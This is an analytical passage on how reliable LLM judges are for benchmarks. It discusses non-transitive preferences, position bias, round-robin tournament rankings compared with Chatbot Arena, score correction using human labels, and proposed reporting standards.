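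*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models and AlpacaEval's instructions, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

The table shows how often the preferences among three models were inconsistent. The researchers chose the models in each row by how far apart they were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard.

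| Gaps between neighbouring models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the inconsistencies depend on the tie rule, and a coherent judge could produce some of them. If it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, each with probability 0.52, both results count as ties. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 0.54 for *x* against *z*, which counts as a win. The figures without ties are a better guide to real cycles, and they are at most 2.9%.

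Non-transitive preferences are more common when the judge shows position bias. For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those 217 prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not the only cause, because some non-transitivity remains when every verdict is stable.

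For these three models, the evidence of another cause comes from a single prompt. The contrast between the two groups also doesn't prove that position bias causes the inconsistency, because prompts with stable verdicts probably had clearer differences in quality, which make a cycle less likely.

A further test with the same three models suggests that a judge can become less sensitive to order while its preferences become less consistent. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, the number of fully stable prompts rose from 217 to 301, but the number with inconsistent preferences also rose, from 68 to 153.

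Averaging both orders gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer inconsistencies than using a single random order. GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly more inconsistencies with averaging. It usually favoured one slot so strongly that averaging left its preference near 0.5, where the tie rule applies.

Most of these inconsistencies disappear in the overall win rates. When Xu and colleagues averaged both orders, they found no cycles among the overall win rates of the 20 models. When they instead used one randomly chosen call per prompt, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A single call is also noisier than an average of repeated calls, so order may not be the only cause.

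Violations can be rare on average and still affect many documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% on SummEval's news summaries, yet between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. Each document has many groups of three summaries, so even a rare violation is likely to occur in at least one of them. Zarei and colleagues also found that cycles were rare in their summary experiment, where they looked only at groups with stable verdicts.

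### A tournament instead of a baseline

Xu and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's ranking depends on the baseline. They ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in two of these rankings.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into ratings. They measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many of the 190 possible pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order.

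| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Tournament | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Tournament, adjusted for length | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

The tournament corrects four or five pairs. Adjusting for the judge's preference for longer responses corrects 17 or 18, so length distorted this ranking far more than the choice of a single baseline did. The comparison provides little evidence about position bias, because the tournament already averages the two orders.

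A tournament among 20 models requires about 612,000 judgements, with 190 pairs of models, 805 prompts and two calls in each order. That is ten times as many as comparing 19 models with one baseline. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that needs fewer judgements because it matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would need five opponents instead of 19, and the final ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament's did.

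Judges flip most on comparisons between close opponents, so each of these comparisons gives less information than you would expect from its number of prompts. The paper doesn't measure this loss.

### Can a sensitive judge give a valid ranking?

If swapping two responses changes a judge's verdict, the verdict partly measures the order in which the responses appear. On this argument, a benchmark made of such verdicts lacks validity, even if its totals are precise.

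Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that individual judgments may be wrong without making a ranking wrong, because the ranking depends only on averages. Showing each model's answers first half the time cancels a judge's preference for one position, using more prompts reduces the remaining noise, and the resulting rankings closely match human ones.

GPT-4-Turbo's results in the AlpacaEval experiment are mixed evidence on how much order sensitivity distorts benchmark results. For each pair among three closely matched models, the judge kept its preference on only 59% to 62% of prompts when the two answers switched places. Yet the full tournament, with the same judge and an adjustment for length, produced a ranking that had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with the human ranking.

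Agreement on individual items is much lower. The best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested reached a kappa of 0.511 with human preferences on MT-Bench. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same difference within one dataset. People and a group of model judges rated 300 responses for traits such as guardedness and deference. On single responses, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models raised the guardedness correlation to 0.78.

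Low agreement on single items can come from the labelling method rather than the judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many items have more than one reasonable rating, but the usual labelling method makes people choose just one. A judge that picks another reasonable rating then appears wrong.

The correlations between rankings also make the judge look better than it is. The 20 models had AlpacaEval win rates from 5.8% to 57.5%, and almost any sensible method would put the weakest below the strongest. The 13 pairs still in a different order are more likely to be models close together in the ranking. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, which analysed more than 40 benchmarks, found that overlooked choices of method can significantly change how well one benchmark appears to agree with another. The range of models compared is probably one of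 these choices.

The reply is convincing for a ranking of models that differ widely, provided the orders are balanced. It is much weaker for a developer checking whether a new version of a model beats the previous one, because the two are likely to be close in quality. More verdicts will then flip when the order is swapped, and the win rate will move towards 50%. The reply does not apply to a student whose mark depends on one verdict, since there is no average to cancel the error.

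Averaging also removes only errors that vary between comparisons. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test that ranked haiku using many pairwise verdicts. Changing only the comparison prompt reshuffled the ranking considerably. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) raises the same concern about a benchmark's rubric, questions and baseline models, which all stay the same when the two responses swap places.

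### An order effect beside a margin of error

Few benchmarks publish their own order effect, but Fronset, a company that compares models on business tasks, does so in *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026). Across 54,334 judgements, its judges gave responses shown first an average of 7.87 out of ten and those shown last an average of 7.73.

Fronset ranks a model on a task only when the 95% confidence interval on its average score is within 0.2 points either way. The gap of 0.14 points is most of that margin, so a model that always came first could gain that much over one that always came last, and the interval would not reflect it. The actual effect on the ranking depends on how evenly Fronset distributes the slots. If stronger models came first more often, some of the gap would be due to their quality.

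### Correcting a score with human labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes using a small set of human labels to estimate how often a judge errs in each direction, then using those estimates to adjust the benchmark score. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both the estimates and the sampling of prompts.

The arithmetic shows why order still matters. Let *θ* be the share of prompts on which X is really better. Sensitivity is the share of those prompts that the judge awards to X, and specificity is the share of the remaining prompts that it awards to the baseline. The judge's score for X is

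*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*)(1 − specificity),

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the judge's stable verdicts are all correct and X is also better on 55% of the unstable prompts.

| Design | Judge's score for X | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
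| X always first | 73% | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| X always second | 33% | 60% | 100% | 55% |
| Balanced | 53% | 80% | 80% | 55% |

The correction recovers the right answer from all three designs, even the two badly distorted ones. But the judge's error rates depend on the slot arrangement, so the human-labelled pairs need the same order design as the benchmark. If a developer measures the error rates with X always first and applies them to a benchmark where X always comes second, the corrected score is −12%, which is impossible. With a weaker slot preference, the same mistake could produce a wrong score that looks plausible.

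### Reporting standards

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance, as the main measure of agreement.
2. Judge pairs in both orders and report the net position bias.
3. Repeat identical prompts at least three times, at temperature zero and without cached answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
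5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the net bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The list leaves out the flip rate, although Norman and colleagues measured it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, passes the fifth check on MT-Bench but flips on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. The second check should therefore require both the net bias and the flip rate.

Kappa reveals no more about a judge's slot preference than accuracy does when the better response comes first in exactly half the pairs and the judge must choose one. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever the judge's slot preference, so kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. In a worked example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge gives one label 60% of the time when the true share is 50%. Its kappa is 0.400, compared with 0.408 for the phi coefficient, a correlation that doesn't penalise the mismatch. If the two labels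 were the slots, a ten-point excess for one slot would lower kappa only 0.008 below phi.

Rao and Callison-Burch focus on how researchers report agreement. Their checklist includes the type of judgement, the treatment of ties and abstentions, the coverage, the full table of agreements and errors, and the level at which the researchers combined the results. How the results are combined can greatly change the agreement figure. In their example, a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one. Pooling all decisions gives about 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55.

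They also warn against treating related decisions as independent when calculating uncertainty, such as a judge's verdicts on the two orders of a pair. If the judge never changes its choice when the order is swapped, the second verdict adds no information. Treating 2,000 verdicts on 1,000 prompts as independent would then make the standard error about 30% too small. Researchers can avoid this by resampling whole prompts and keeping both verdicts for each prompt together.

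In October 2026 Google published guidance for companies that use model judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance recommends that teams score the same output several times to see how much the results vary, compare the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and use several judges. Using several judges includes giving each criterion to a separate evaluator and running at least two different models on the same output.

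Google's guidance warns that reversing two options can alter a verdict, but none of the checks that Lagonsin describes would reliably detect this. Repeating a prompt leaves the order unchanged, and two models that favour the same position will agree because of that shared bias. A team would have to add a test that swaps the options and compares the verdicts.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a datasheet for each judge, as manufacturers do for measuring instruments. The datasheet would report false preferences caused by position, and how the judge responds to surface changes that don't affect quality and to controlled differences in quality. The tests with controlled differences matter because a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) also distinguishes consistency from validity, for judges that check legal compliance,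 and tests them against 49 examples with known answers.

Flip rates depend on the pairs being judged, so a benchmark's readers need figures for its particular comparison as well as the judge's datasheet. For model X, it would be enough to report a score of 53% with balanced orders, 73% when its answer is shown first and 33% when it is shown second, along with flips on 40% of prompts. Readers can work out every other score in the first table of this section from those four numbers.
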